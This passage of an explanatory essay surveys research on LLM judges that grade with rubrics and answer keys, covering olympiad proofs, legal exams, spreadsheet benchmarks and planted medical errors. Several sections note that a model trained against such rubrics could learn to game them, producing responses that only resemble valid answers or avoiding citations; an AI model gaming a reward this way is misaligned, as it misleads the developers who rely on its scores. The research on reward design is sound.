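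A marking scheme encourages this by dividing one judgement into several. A judge that grades the whole proof at once has to consider how an early error affects everything after it, while one that works down the scheme can award each line separately. The problem could be worse if a developer sends each criterion in a separate call, because the call then doesn't include the results for earlier criteria. An author could guard against this by writing the dependency into the criterion, for example "Applies Hall's theorem to a correctly defined network".

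According to the appendix, larger models don't have this problem, but another of its cases contradicts that. Gemini 3 Pro, a frontier model, penalised the wrong definition in the cupcake proof, then gave full credit for the two steps that relied on it. Its average was 5.25. Reasoning may matter more than size here. With the key, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a QWK of 0.63 when it reasoned before grading and 0.23 when it didn't.

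The design of Trojan-Bench probably makes the effect unusually strong. Each faulty proof began as a correct solution, so it keeps much of the vocabulary and structure that the scheme describes. On these proofs, Qwen3.5-9B, run without reasoning, had a QWK of 0.06 without the key and 0.02 with it. On ProofBench, where models wrote the proofs from scratch, the key raised its QWK from 0.47 to 0.70. Weak judges may be misled most by responses that follow the expected route closely but contain an error, and a model trained against a marking scheme could learn to produce such responses.

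Taking more votes doesn't solve the problem, because the votes repeat the same error. Gemini 3 Pro's 16 attempts all agreed on 38 of the 48 proofs. A method called MABGrader worked better. The model writes a defence of every grade from 0 to 7, and a separate call scores how well each defence holds up, with later calls concentrated on the most promising grades. MABGrader raised Gemini's QWK from 0.45 to 0.63 and cut its average overrating from 1.4 points to 0.3. Ties go to the lower grade, so some of the improvement may come from built-in strictness.

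Fine-tuning also helped a small judge, Qwen3.5-9B, use the key. The training data consisted of other proofs with planted errors and excluded the 2025 olympiad. After training, the model's QWK on Trojan-Bench rose from 0.02 to 0.23 with the key, but only from 0.06 to 0.08 without it. The model apparently learned more about applying a grading scheme than about finding errors unaided.

### How small a judge can be

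The inexpensive judges that matched frontier models on the Taiwanese examinations were recent products of leading laboratories. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested much smaller ones, Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The judges applied rubrics of 6 to 11 criteria to answers to science questions. Their verdicts on each criterion were compared with GPT-4o's, so the scores measure how closely a small judge agrees with a larger one. In a human check on a companion dataset of general prompts, agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts was 90.9%, weighted by importance.

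Xie and colleagues obtained each verdict in three ways. They had the judge write "yes" or "no", compared the probabilities it assigned to those two words, and used a probe, a simple classifier that takes the judge's internal activations as input. They trained the probe on GPT-4o's verdicts for 1,000 questions without changing the judge itself. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria.

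| Judge | Written verdict | Word probabilities | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

The 1.7B model's written verdicts were poor, mostly because it passed criteria that GPT-4o had failed. It did this in 33.7% of all decisions and made the opposite error in only 4.2%. For example, one question asks for the main process that releases energy in stars, and the response says only that hydrogen becomes helium through nuclear fusion. One criterion also requires the response to explain that fusion converts mass into energy. The model passed this criterion, apparently because the response was on topic.

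Chandak and colleagues had found that a Qwen3 model of the same size could match final answers in competition mathematics almost perfectly. The two experiments used different measures and prompts, but together they suggest that the minimum size for a judge depends heavily on the key. Comparing two numbers takes less ability than checking whether a paragraph contains a particular explanation. Results on the companion dataset are consistent with this. Its rubrics combine explicit constraints with general qualities and were easier for the 8B model, whose written verdicts reached a weighted accuracy of 0.888.

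The probe's success shows that the 1.7B model's activations contain much of the information needed to judge a criterion, even when its written verdict is wrong. But the probe had an advantage because it was trained on GPT-4o's verdicts on similar responses. Fine-tuning the same model on such verdicts raised its written-verdict score from 0.443 to 0.708. When the test also included responses from two unfamiliar models, the probe's score fell to 0.741, still far above the 0.394 for written verdicts without fine-tuning.

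Xie and colleagues then used the judges as rewards to train a 4B model on science questions, and GPT-4o scored the results against the rubrics. The model's score rose from 0.232 to 0.643 with the 1.7B probe and to 0.594 with the 8B judge's written verdicts. The confidence intervals overlap, so the probe was not clearly better, but the 8B judge took 10.7 times as much judging time. GPT-4o had also supplied the probe's training labels, which may have given the probe an advantage in the final scoring.

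A more accurate judge didn't always provide a better reward. The 8B probe agreed with GPT-4o more often than the 1.7B probe on the fixed test, yet the model trained with it reached only 0.506. In the eight groups of responses examined, the 8B probe gave nearly the same reward to every response in a group, so training had little signal for favoring one response over another.

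## Correct answers that the key did not expect

A judge can follow its key perfectly and still fail a good response. Premise 5 of the argument for answer keys, that a response deserves credit exactly when it matches the criteria, can break down in three cases. The response may reach the expected result by another route, as the nested-squares proof does. It may reach a different result that is just as defensible, as when two law students draw opposite conclusions from the same facts. Or it may correctly answer a question that the key gets wrong.

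An answer key's author can list other methods and other correct results in advance, but has no reason to list the right answer if they have the wrong one in mind.

### Literal judges and open criteria

A literal judge passes a response only if it matches the text of the criterion. The table compares this judge with one that has an open criterion, such as "The answer is correct and well reasoned".

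| The response | Literal judge, result criterion | Literal judge, route criterion | Judge with an open criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes another route to the expected result | Passes it | Fails it | Passes it if the judge can follow the route |
| Reaches another defensible result | Fails it | Fails it where the two arguments part | Passes it if the judge sees that both results are defensible |
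| Is right where the key is wrong | Fails it | Fails it if the mistake is in the named step | Passes it if the judge can tell that it is right |

Every pass in the last column depends on the judge's ability. The last condition is probably the hardest to meet, because the author is usually the stronger model and has already got the question wrong. But the judge has an advantage over the author because it can read the response. If the response explains why the expected answer is wrong, checking that explanation may be easier than finding the error without help.

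A program is the most literal judge. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from SpreadsheetBench v2, a benchmark of business spreadsheets. The model must repair a workbook for a leveraged buyout, the purchase of a company mostly with borrowed money. The faults include typed-in numbers that should be formulas. The benchmark's reference workbook still has one rate typed in as 0.053. A model instead linked that rate to a cell that adds its two components, 0.018 and 0.035, which gives the same value.

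The benchmark's program marked all 21 cells that needed changing as correct, but it failed the workbook because it counted 46 unwanted changes elsewhere, including the link. A model judge using a rubric that accepted equivalent links gave the same workbook full marks. The worked example verifies only the cell with the link, so some of the other 45 differences may have been real errors.

### When accepting alternatives backfires

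An advisory key lets the judge accept unexpected answers. In the experiments with olympiad proofs, such flexible instructions made only the strongest judge more accurate. General leniency partly explains this, but base rates are also a problem for weak judges.

Suppose 30 of 100 responses don't match the key, and of those, 10 are valid alternatives and 20 are wrong. The table shows how three judges might handle them.

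| Judge | Valid alternatives passed | Wrong responses passed | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, fails everything that doesn't match | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 10 |
| Strong, accepts alternatives | 9 of 10 | 2 of 20 | 3 |
| Weak, accepts alternatives | 8 of 10 | 10 of 20 | 12 |

The weak judge recognises most of the valid alternatives, yet it makes more mistakes than a judge that rejects them all. In general, let a be the share of unmatched responses that are valid, v the share of valid ones that the judge passes, and u the share of wrong ones that it passes. Accepting alternatives reduces the number of mistakes only if a × v is greater than (1 − a) × u, or:

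v / u > (1 − a) / a

In the example, the right-hand side is 2. The strong judge's ratio is 9 and the weak judge's is 1.6. If only one in 20 unmatched responses were valid, the ratio would have to exceed 19, and even the strong judge would make fewer mistakes by rejecting them all. This comparison treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but a developer may not.

The weak judge passes wrong responses because the key often doesn't help it tell a second right answer from a wrong one. Both differ from the key, and both may be fluent, orderly and confident. Training can make the problem worse by teaching the model to produce responses that merely look like valid alternatives. A smaller share of the alternatives are then valid, and the judge passes a larger share of the wrong ones.

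Better repairs settle as much as possible before the judge reads the response, or pass the hard cases to someone else.

### One expert's incidental choices

Route criteria often get into a rubric because its author worked from one good answer. Tkachenko and colleagues tried a method of this kind while developing Rubricon, their system for writing rubrics. One model call compared a response with a human expert's answer and listed the response's flaws, and another turned any flaws the rubric didn't cover into new criteria. These criteria tended to require the expert's particular details and choices, which would penalise valid alternatives just for being different. Tkachenko and colleagues left the step out of the final system, though they don't report how often it went wrong.

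The final system looks for gaps without comparing a response with an expert's answer:

1. A model writes a response that meets every criterion in the current rubric.
2. A reviewer that sees only the task and this response lists what a careful answer would still need.
3. A third call decides which of these omissions should become criteria.

A similar sequence starts with a deliberately weak response that still satisfies the rubric. In both sequences, the last call must apply an "inverse test", which checks whether a response could answer the central question correctly by another valid route and still fail the proposed criterion. If it could, the author has to drop the criterion or lower its weight. A second test, the "negative test", checks whether a response could meet the criterion and still get the central question wrong. If it could, the author has to drop the criterion or label it minor.

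The criterion "Uses induction from n = 1" fails the inverse test because the nested-squares proof is correct without induction. It also fails the negative test because a faulty induction can start from n = 1. "Concludes that the sum is n²" passes the inverse test but fails the negative test, because that result is given in the question and a faulty proof can end with it.

By premise 5, a criterion passes both tests only if every correct response meets it and no incorrect response does. When a question has one correct value, the result criterion can pass. For a proof or a research plan, hardly any specific criterion will, so the author has three options with different drawbacks.

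Dropping the criterion adds no decisions for the judge, but it makes the rubric less thorough. In the football-scheduling task, for example, the route criteria are there to catch lucky guesses, which could pass without them.

Lowering the route criterion's weight also leaves the judge's work unchanged, and it reduces the penalty for valid alternatives without removing it. If the result criterion is worth five points, a correct answer reached by another valid route loses half the marks when the route criterion is also worth five, and a sixth when it is worth one.

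Rewording the criterion to credit any valid method removes the penalty for correct answers that use an unexpected one. But with a criterion like "Proves the claim by induction or another valid method", the judge must decide whether an unfamiliar method is valid, as it would under an open criterion.

The inverse test also depends on the author's imagination. An author who knows only the induction proof will see nothing wrong with requiring induction. At least this work falls to the stronger model, and only once per task.

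Tkachenko and colleagues didn't evaluate the inverse test separately. They compared the rankings of the same responses under Rubricon's rubrics and expert-written ones on four benchmarks. The two stages that apply the test raised the average rank correlation from 0.362 to 0.395, but those stages also add criteria, which could explain the whole gain. The expert rubrics are also an imperfect standard, because they may contain incidental choices. Tkachenko and colleagues noticed that HealthBench's human-written answers don't score highly on its physician-written rubrics. The answers may be mediocre, or the rubrics may require things that a good answer doesn't need.

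An author could also consult a panel. Aich and colleagues had five simulated experts vote on whether each criterion was essential, then calculated a content validity ratio:

ratio = (votes for "essential" − half the panel) / (half the panel)

With four votes out of five, the ratio is (4 − 2.5)/2.5, or 0.6. It ranges from −1 to 1. When Aich and colleagues inserted rigid criteria into 15 rubrics in different proportions, the average ratio fell steadily as the proportion rose, at a rate equivalent to a drop of 1.35 for an entirely rigid rubric. This makes sense, because an expert who knows several routes is unlikely to call any one of them essential. The panel's votes and the study's other signals were worse at distinguishing rigid criteria from misaligned ones, so a rubric's author would still have to work out what was wrong.

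### Judging later answers by earlier choices

An early choice in a long piece of work can change what counts as correct later. *Beyond Unit Tests* (Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro, 2026) describes a grader built for university assignments where this happens. Students submit Jupyter notebooks, which combine code, its output and written analysis.

In the running example, a student removes one input from a predictive model, justifies the choice, retrains the model, reports how the error changed, and compares the two versions. Several inputs are reasonable to remove, and each leads to a different error and comparison. Whether the analysis in a notebook is correct therefore depends on which input the student removed.

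A model first writes a rubric from the instructor's solution. A second call, the "softening" pass, keeps the points for each criterion but rewrites anything that depends on that solution. The table shows the paper's three examples and what the judge must decide after each rewrite.

| Criterion from the instructor's solution | After softening | What the judge now has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the number of bedrooms | Removes any input, with a coherent justification | Whether the justification is good enough |
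| Rescales the data with a tool called StandardScaler | Uses any equivalent preparation of the data | Whether another method is equivalent |
| Reports the instructor's error value | Reports a value consistent with the student's own run | Whether the value agrees with the notebook's output |

Some of these changes are more demanding than others. The first is effectively an open criterion. The last still gives the judge an expected value to match, but that value now comes from the student's notebook, as it does under the "error carried forward" rule in school examinations. The second falls somewhere between, since the judge needs to know which methods do the same job.

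The judge marks two to four linked questions in a single call, so it can detect when a student justified removing the number of bedrooms but removed the floor area instead. It can also penalise a mistake once rather than in every answer that depends on it. Sending each criterion in a separate call would hide the student's earlier choices. By default the judge doesn't see the instructor's solution, because Hajizada and colleagues expect that seeing it would push the judge toward one implementation.

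Two instructors and the system graded 26 questions in each of five students' notebooks. Cohen's kappa was 0.77 between the two instructors, and 0.87 and 0.84 between the system and each instructor. On 171 older submissions from nine assignments, the recommended model's totals correlated with the teaching staff's at 0.73 to 0.98. The average difference was about 4% of the maximum mark on the best assignment and 20% on the worst. One run over a class of 23 cost about $2.41, and marking by hand was estimated to take ten hours.

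Consistency depended greatly on the model. Over five runs on the same notebooks, GPT-4.1 gave 65.2% of students the same total every time. GPT-5, which doesn't allow the setting that minimises randomness, did so for only 13.0%.

These results are encouraging for the whole system but provide little evidence about unexpected answers. Hajizada and colleagues report that softening improved consistency, but they publish no comparison with unsoftened rubrics and no separate figures for students whose solutions differed from the instructor's. The two instructors were also among the system's creators. Questions that asked for interpretation remained the main source of uncertainty, as one would expect from the table, because softening leaves the most to the judge on those questions. To deal with this, course staff edited each rubric, which took 15 to 30 minutes per assignment, and reviewed every grade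 before release.

### Several reference solutions

Instead of loosening one solution, an author can collect many. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, did this for olympiad proofs, using solutions that people had posted on a mathematics forum. Their grader works in five steps:

1. It sorts the posted solutions into groups that share the same main ideas in the same order, and keeps one solution from each group.
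2. It finds the group whose main ideas most closely match the response's, giving priority to how many match in order from the start.
3. It breaks that group's solution into main ideas and smaller steps.
4. It distributes seven points among the main ideas.
5. It grades the response with the resulting rubric.

The first, third and fourth steps don't depend on the response, so a developer can run them once per problem and store the results.

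Matching is used because even a capable judge that can solve a problem by one route may be unable to assess how far an incomplete attempt by another route has progressed. Awarding partial credit requires knowing how that attempt could be finished.

One version of the rubric gives points for each milestone, which a response reaches by proving the same intermediate statement as the reference solution, or an equivalent one. This is still a route criterion, but it covers every route that passes through that statement. Another version gives more points to ideas that are harder to think of. The table shows how far each version's grades were from human grades on average, in points out of seven. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the grader in every case.

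| Version | MathArena proofs | IMO Shortlist proofs |
|---|---|---|
| One call, no reference solution | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Nearest solution, no rubric | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Nearest solution with a plain rubric | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| Rubric by milestones | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| Rubric by difficulty of the idea | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| Milestones and difficulty combined | 1.50 | 1.36 |

Most of the improvement came from adding a rubric. The milestone version was better than the plain one, clearly on the first set and slightly on the second. Combining milestones with difficulty made the grader worse. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the two are incompatible, because a difficulty score belongs to a step in one particular solution, while a milestone doesn't have to. None of the versions uses a single fixed solution for every response, so the comparison can't show how much it helped to match each response to the nearest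 solution.

The method requires the judge to recognise equivalent statements in different notation, which takes mathematical ability. The judge also has to choose the nearest group even when none is close, so a proof that uses an approach nobody posted gets a rubric written for a different approach. The results don't show how such proofs fared.

The grader also treats any contradiction between a response and the reference solution as an error in the response. In mathematics, this rule doesn't penalize a correct alternative proof if the reference is correct, because two correct proofs can't contradict each other. But the reference may be wrong, because the sorting prompt keeps attempts that may be incorrect and selects each group's representative for brevity, directness and typesetting. In law, the rule would fail even with a perfect reference, because two sound answers can contradict each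 other.

### Opposed conclusions in law

Suppose a shop's website mistakenly lists a €900 laptop for €90. A customer orders it and receives an automatic email confirming the order. An exam asks whether the customer can demand the laptop. One student argues that the email accepted the order, so there is a contract. Another argues that it only acknowledged receipt, so there isn't. Both positions may be defensible, depending on the wording of the email.

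In Germany, examiners must not mark a defensible solution as wrong if the candidate argues it consistently and with weighty reasons. The Federal Constitutional Court established this rule in 1991, according to *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers. A weakly argued position can still earn a lower mark than a strongly argued one. Another rule forbids counting one error twice, so if a candidate decides an early question wrongly, examiners can't penalise later reasoning merely because it follows from that decision.

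A result criterion such as "Concludes that there is a contract" violates the first rule. Nagl proposes criteria that give credit for the argument whatever its conclusion, for example "Decides whether the email accepted the order and gives a reason based on its wording". This works when the dispute affects only the conclusion. If the dispute also determines which questions come next, the rubric needs a separate path for each defensible position.

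In the laptop case, a student who finds a contract must go on to consider whether the shop can cancel it because of the pricing mistake. For a student who finds no contract, that question doesn't arise. Nagl distinguishes three situations:

- If the student defensibly finds no contract, the cancellation question neither earns nor loses points, unless the exam tells students to answer it anyway.
- If the student wrongly finds no contract, the judge assesses what follows against the student's own decision. The examiner decides how heavily the original mistake counts.
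- If the student makes a new error later on, it counts separately in either case.

A judge therefore has to record why a step is missing, and "not applicable" must be a different verdict from "not met". The verdict alone doesn't determine the score. Suppose the contract question is worth four points and the cancellation question six, and a student defensibly stops after the first with all four points. Marking the work out of ten gives 40%, which penalizes the student for a legally sound answer, while marking it out of four gives 100%, the same as a perfect full-length answer. Nagl leaves this to a rule that the examiner sets, with the aim that each path should offer comparable opportunities to score.

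The author does most of the extra work in this design, having to foresee the defensible positions and weigh their paths. But the judge still has to decide whether a reason is good enough, which can take considerable legal knowledge. A judge could easily find a reason based on the email's wording without being able to tell whether a lawyer would take it seriously. Nagl also wants the judge to quote the passage that earns each credit and a program to check that the passage exists, which would catch invented quotations but not bad arguments.

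If an answer takes an approach that nobody foresaw, Nagl sends it to the examiner. This is sensible in a German examination, where the examiner has to read every script anyway. It is much harder to do in training, where a judge may grade hundreds of thousands of responses. A developer could send the unforeseen answers to a stronger model or leave them out of training. Leaving them out would avoid rewarding bad alternatives, but the model would also get no reward for good ones.

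Nobody has shown that a model judge can apply such a rubric as intended. Nagl found no automatic legal grader that researchers had tested on alternative paths or follow-on errors. On BenGER, a benchmark of German case solutions that Nagl helped create, a judge with a reference solution disagreed with human graders most about presentation and about results reached by other lines of reasoning. Open criteria may not solve this problem. On the Thai bar essays, no model reproduced the examiners' defensible minority view. That dispute was between examiners grading the same answers, but a judge that leans toward the common view could well reject a student's argument against it.

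Nagl proposes a two-part test for a judge. An examiner first changes the position in a real answer to another defensible one, keeping the argument equally good, and the score should stay the same. The examiner then removes the decisive reason, and the score should fall. A judge may simply be lenient if it passes only the first part, or may be matching the expected conclusion if it passes only the second.

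### When the key is wrong

Listing more alternatives doesn't help if the key's author believes a false answer. Someone has to suspect that the key is wrong, and ordinary grading gives no reason to, because scores under a wrong key look like scores on a difficult question.

Hasanbeig and colleagues found wrong keys by looking at disagreements. Their system, RubricCraft, writes a rubric for a spreadsheet task using the differences between the original workbook and the reference workbook. Solver models then attempt the task, a judge grades the attempts, and another model checks for signs of a faulty rubric, such as a criterion that many attempts fail. The system re-examines the evidence for those failures to decide whether the attempts or the criterion is at fault, and repairs the criterion if necessary.

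Different solvers exposed different problems in the rubrics. Hasanbeig and colleagues repaired the same initial rubrics for 259 tasks in two separate processes, one using an attempt by a single model and the other using attempts by models from three families. The first process changed 30 rubrics and the second changed 29, but only nine rubrics changed in both. The single model's attempt had exposed no problem in the other 20 rubrics that the second process changed.

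AI agents audited 19 of those 20 repairs by checking the cells where the solvers' workbooks differed from the reference. They judged that 11 repairs improved the rubric, four were neutral and four made it worse. They also found the reference workbook wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks. These tasks had drawn attention because of disagreement, so this doesn't mean that over half of the benchmark's references are wrong. Human experts did not confirm the agents' findings.

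In at least one of the four bad repairs, the new rubric accepted a mistake that all three solvers had made. Across these 19 tasks, the repaired rubrics passed 61% of the GPT-6 Astra outputs that the benchmark counts as wrong, up from 11% before the repairs. Part of this increase is a correction, since the benchmark relies on the faulty references, and part comes from accepting wrong answers. Hasanbeig and colleagues don't give the proportions.

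A simple calculation shows why agreement among solvers is a reason to check the key but not to replace it. Suppose 5% of keys are wrong. When a key is wrong, all three solvers agree on the right answer 60% of the time. When a key is right, they all agree on the same wrong answer 2% of the time. If they agree with one another and disagree with the key, the probability that the key is wrong is:

(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.61

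If the solvers share mistakes 10% of the time instead of 2%, the probability that the key is wrong falls to 0.24. Models trained on similar data may well share mistakes, which is one reason to use several model families. In both cases, the disagreement raises the probability of a wrong key far above the original 5%. But a system that always adopted the solvers' answer would replace many correct keys with wrong ones.

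Without this re-examination, an answer key could only have repeated its author's mistake. An open criterion would have allowed the right verdict, but the judge would have had to find the correct spreadsheet values itself. The judge in these experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the three solvers. If it had solved a task correctly, it might have recognised the other correct workbooks. If it shared the solvers' mistake, it would probably have passed all the workbooks with no disagreement to alert anyone, whereas a wrong key can visibly conflict with good responses.

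The re-examination takes at least as much ability as writing the rubric did, because the auditor has to work out which of two answers is right. RubricCraft gives that work to capable agents and limits it to the few tasks where solvers and rubric disagree. The cheap judge then receives a corrected key and has no more to decide than before. The added judgement and the extra attempts are both part of preparing the rubric, and even the basic version with one solver used about 14 model requests per task.

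The method can't catch every wrong key. If the author and all the solvers make the same mistake, the responses match the key and the wrong answers earn full marks.

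## Wrong answers that the criteria do not catch

An answer key can be entirely right and still pass a wrong answer, because the judge checks the response only for the things the key's author listed. A mistake about anything else does not lower the score unless another criterion covers it. An open criterion such as "All the medical advice is accurate" covers any error in that advice, including ones nobody foresaw, but the judge catches only the errors it recognises.

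### A dose a hundred times too high

Farrow and colleagues illustrate the first problem with two versions of a medical answer, one that gives a safe instruction and one that raises the dose a hundredfold. The same judge, using the same rubric, gave them indistinguishable scores.

The fever rubric shows how this can happen. Suppose a response tells the parent to have a doctor see the baby today, lists the warning signs and explains how to take the temperature, but also recommends a fever medicine at a hundred times the correct dose. It earns all 9 points, because it meets all three criteria and none of them mentions medicine. Even a judge with a doctor's knowledge would give it full marks if it followed the rubric.

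If a response recommends the right medicine at the wrong dose, a criterion that names the medicine won't catch the error. A criterion that states the right dose would, but its author would only think to write it if they expected responses to discuss dosing. It would also have to be conditional ("If the response gives a dose, the dose is ..."), or it would penalise a good answer that leaves the dose to the doctor.

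The open criterion about accurate advice does not require the rubric's author to foresee the error. Most judges would probably notice a hundredfold overdose, though a doubled dose is easier to miss. Even if the judge notices, the error may lower the weighted score too little. If the open criterion is worth 3 points, the dangerous response scores 9 out of 12, or 0.75, the same as Response A from the original example, whose only fault is leaving out the warning signs. To prevent this, the author would have to make the criterion mandatory, so that failing it reduces the whole score to zero.

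### Thirteen kinds of planted error

Farrow and colleagues measured how often rubrics miss such errors by planting them in otherwise unchanged answers. They drew up a list of 13 error types from the medical literature and revised it with clinicians. The procedure had five steps:

1. OpenAI's o3 answered questions from three medical benchmarks.
2. Two models independently decided which error types could fit each answer. A type went forward only if both agreed.
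3. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, added one error of that type without seeing the rubric.
4. A program checked that the edit was small. A model then checked that the answer contained exactly one new error, that the error could affect diagnosis or management, and that the text still read naturally.
5. A judge scored the original and altered answers separately, using the benchmark's own rubric, with one call per criterion.

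Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, then examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, two per pair. In 80.3% of the reviews, they said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. In one answer about a child's ear infection, for example, the edit replaced "acetaminophen or ibuprofen" with "aspirin", which can cause a dangerous condition called Reye's syndrome in children.

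The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the pairs. Much of their disagreement was about errors that add false support to a claim without contradicting the advice. One answer about hair transplants cited an invented registry study to support a correct figure. A doctor thought this might persuade a patient to have the operation, but a physiotherapist thought it wouldn't change the patient's management.

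The table shows how the rubrics scored the pairs. LiveMedBench uses real cases from online medical forums and consultations, and HealthBench Professional consists of tasks that doctors wrote for clinical work.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Original scores higher | Same score | Altered answer scores higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
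| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

The most common outcome on every benchmark was no change in the score. HealthBench Professional did worst, probably in part because its rubrics average only about two criteria per question, compared with 11 for HealthBench.

Nobody had verified the original answers, so some may have contained errors. This matters little for the ties, because the altered answer had at least one additional error and still received the same score. The planted errors may also differ from the ones models make naturally, so these percentages don't measure how often the criteria miss real errors.

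### Which errors the rubrics missed

The next table gives the HealthBench results by error type. Its last column shows how often the rubric had no question-specific criterion about the changed content, as judged by a majority vote of three language models.

| Error type | What the altered answer does | Original scores higher | Same score | No criterion on the changed content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
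| Under-triage | Advises waiting when care is urgent | 72.8% | 23.6% | 24% |
| Treatment error | Recommends treatment that contradicts the evidence | 60.5% | 34.0% | 45% |
| Missed contraindication | Recommends a drug that is unsafe for this patient | 56.7% | 38.7% | 47% |
| Over-triage | Urges emergency care without need | 46.6% | 41.8% | 47% |
| Omission | Leaves out a critical step or safeguard | 33.6% | 55.8% | 35% |
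| Wrong diagnosis | Names the wrong condition | 31.3% | 56.0% | 41% |
| Overgeneralisation | Extends a finding beyond the group it came from | 20.3% | 69.7% | 64% |
| Dosage error | Gives the wrong dose or schedule | 19.9% | 68.5% | 72% |
| Additional diagnosis | Adds a condition that nobody has tested for | 19.0% | 66.8% | 80% |
| Evidence fabrication | Cites an invented study, statistic or guideline | 18.8% | 65.6% | 95% |
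| Overconfidence | States an uncertain conclusion as certain | 17.8% | 72.6% | 79% |
| Threshold error | Gives the wrong cut-off for taking action | 15.8% | 71.9% | 88% |
| Failure to seek information | Doesn't ask for details or tests it needs (6 pairs only) | 0.0% | 67.0% | 33% |

The rubrics were worst at catching threshold errors, overconfidence, fabricated evidence, additional diagnoses and dosage errors. Their results on these error types were statistically indistinguishable from chance. The reviewers all agreed that every dosage and threshold error they saw could change diagnosis or management, though they saw only nine pairs of each.

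The last column explains much of the pattern. A doctor writing a rubric can tell from the question that a case is urgent and will probably include a criterion about urgency, but can't list every drug, number and study that a response might mention. Overall, 66% of the altered answers had no question-specific criterion on the changed content.

A longer rubric doesn't necessarily help. HealthBench questions with more criteria had fewer ties, but their rubrics were no better for distinguishing the original answer from the altered one. When the scores differed, the original scored higher 88% of the time with the shortest rubrics and only 68% of the time with the longest. Judges don't always give the same verdict twice, so each extra criterion adds another chance for the scores to differ for reasons unrelated to the alteration. This inconsistency probably also explains many of the cases in which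 the altered answer scored higher.

Even criteria about the changed content often failed to separate the answers. A single criterion of this kind had a paired AUROC of 0.609, meaning that the share of cases in which it favoured the original was about 22 percentage points higher than the share in which it favoured the altered answer (2 × 0.609 − 1 ≈ 0.22). For example, a criterion can require that the response recommend a drug without specifying the dose, so an answer with the wrong dose still meets it.

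### Where a better judge helps

HealthBench also reuses 34 criteria across many questions. These are broader than the question-specific criteria and so closer to open criteria. They detected treatment errors about as well as the specific criteria about the changed content (AUROC 0.667 against 0.677) and did no worse on needless emergency referrals. They performed at about chance on wrong thresholds (0.501), while the specific criteria reached 0.638. A judge can often tell from general knowledge that a treatment is wrong or a referral unnecessary, but a wrong threshold is harder to recognize because it looks much like a correct one.

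Farrow and colleagues had three judges grade another set of 2,039 altered HealthBench answers. On additional diagnoses, GPT-4.1 did little better than chance at 0.512, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.780. On threshold errors, all three judges scored between 0.53 and 0.55. A better judge therefore caught some errors that the rubric's writers hadn't foreseen, but not others. The judges also agreed less on the reused criteria than on the specific ones, as usually happens when criteria leave more to the judge.

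The rubrics also preferred the original less often when a stronger model had written the answers. They preferred it in 46.7% of pairs when the answers came from OpenBioLLM-70B, a weak medical model, and in 30.8% when they came from o3. Longer answers explain roughly 40% of the difference between models, and the rest remains unexplained. If this pattern holds more widely, errors will become harder to catch as models improve.

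### Criteria for known types of error

A rubric writer who can't predict the exact mistake can still name its type. Farrow and colleagues turned their 13 definitions into criteria, each with a 7-point penalty, and had GPT-4.1 apply them to the original and altered answers. One criterion penalises a response that recommends the correct treatment at the wrong dose.

These criteria are open by the first of the two tests for an answer key, because they don't state the right dose, diagnosis or threshold. The experiment therefore measures how well a judge finds an error when the criteria specify the kind of error but not the correct answer.

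They also tried a fact-checker on 380 pairs that had tied under the original rubrics. GPT-4.1 split each answer into about 32 claims, searched the web for each one, and decided whether the results supported it. The table gives the percentage of answers each method flagged. For the fact-checker, a flag counts only if it concerns the passage the edit changed, or the corresponding passage in the original.

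| Error type | Criterion, altered | Criterion, original | Search, altered | Search, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence fabrication | 90.6 | 1.1 | 100.0 | 54.3 |
| Over-triage | 86.4 | 0.0 | 55.6 | 52.8 |
| Treatment error | 61.8 | 0.0 | 97.2 | 61.1 |
| Under-triage | 43.6 | 0.0 | 69.0 | 62.1 |
| Dosage error | 30.8 | 1.4 | 83.3 | 55.6 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 27.1 | 0.0 | 80.0 | 40.0 |
| Threshold error | 16.7 | 1.8 | 61.1 | 52.8 |

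Most of the targeted criteria rarely flagged unaltered answers, but the criterion about failing to seek information flagged about 45% of the 500 unaltered answers, which makes it useless as a penalty. The criteria for omissions and overgeneralisation caught only about 2% and 1% of the errors, respectively.

The judge didn't reach 90.6% on fabricated evidence by telling real studies from invented ones. Farrow and colleagues replaced the fabricated studies in 30 altered answers with real ones published after 2024, and GPT-4.1 still marked 29 of them as fabricated. Its explanation was sometimes that a study from 2026 must be fictional because 2026 was in the future. It also rejected 8 of 10 real studies from before 2024. The false-alarm rate on the original answers may be low only because few of them cited a specific study. If so, training a model on this criterion would teach it not to cite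 evidence at all.

A rubric that contains both kinds of criterion may still miss many errors. Among answers altered to contain a dosage error, at most 28% had a specific criterion on the changed content, and the targeted criterion caught 31%. If the two kinds were independent and the judge applied every specific criterion perfectly, together they would catch 1 − (0.72 × 0.69), or about half.

The fact-checker found many more of the dosage errors than the judge did, even though both used GPT-4.1. The model could evidently recognise many errors once it had something to compare them with. Overall, the fact-checker flagged the planted error in 78% of the altered answers. But it also flagged the corresponding passage in 55% of the originals, and for needless emergency referrals the two rates were almost equal.

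If one passage in ten contains an error, then at these rates only about one in seven flagged passages would contain one. Some of the flagged originals may actually have been wrong, in which case the checker did better than this. Better sources might also help. Farrow and colleagues considered a more thorough system called MedScore, but it produced about 170 claims per answer, more than they had the resources to verify.

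### Training against an answer key

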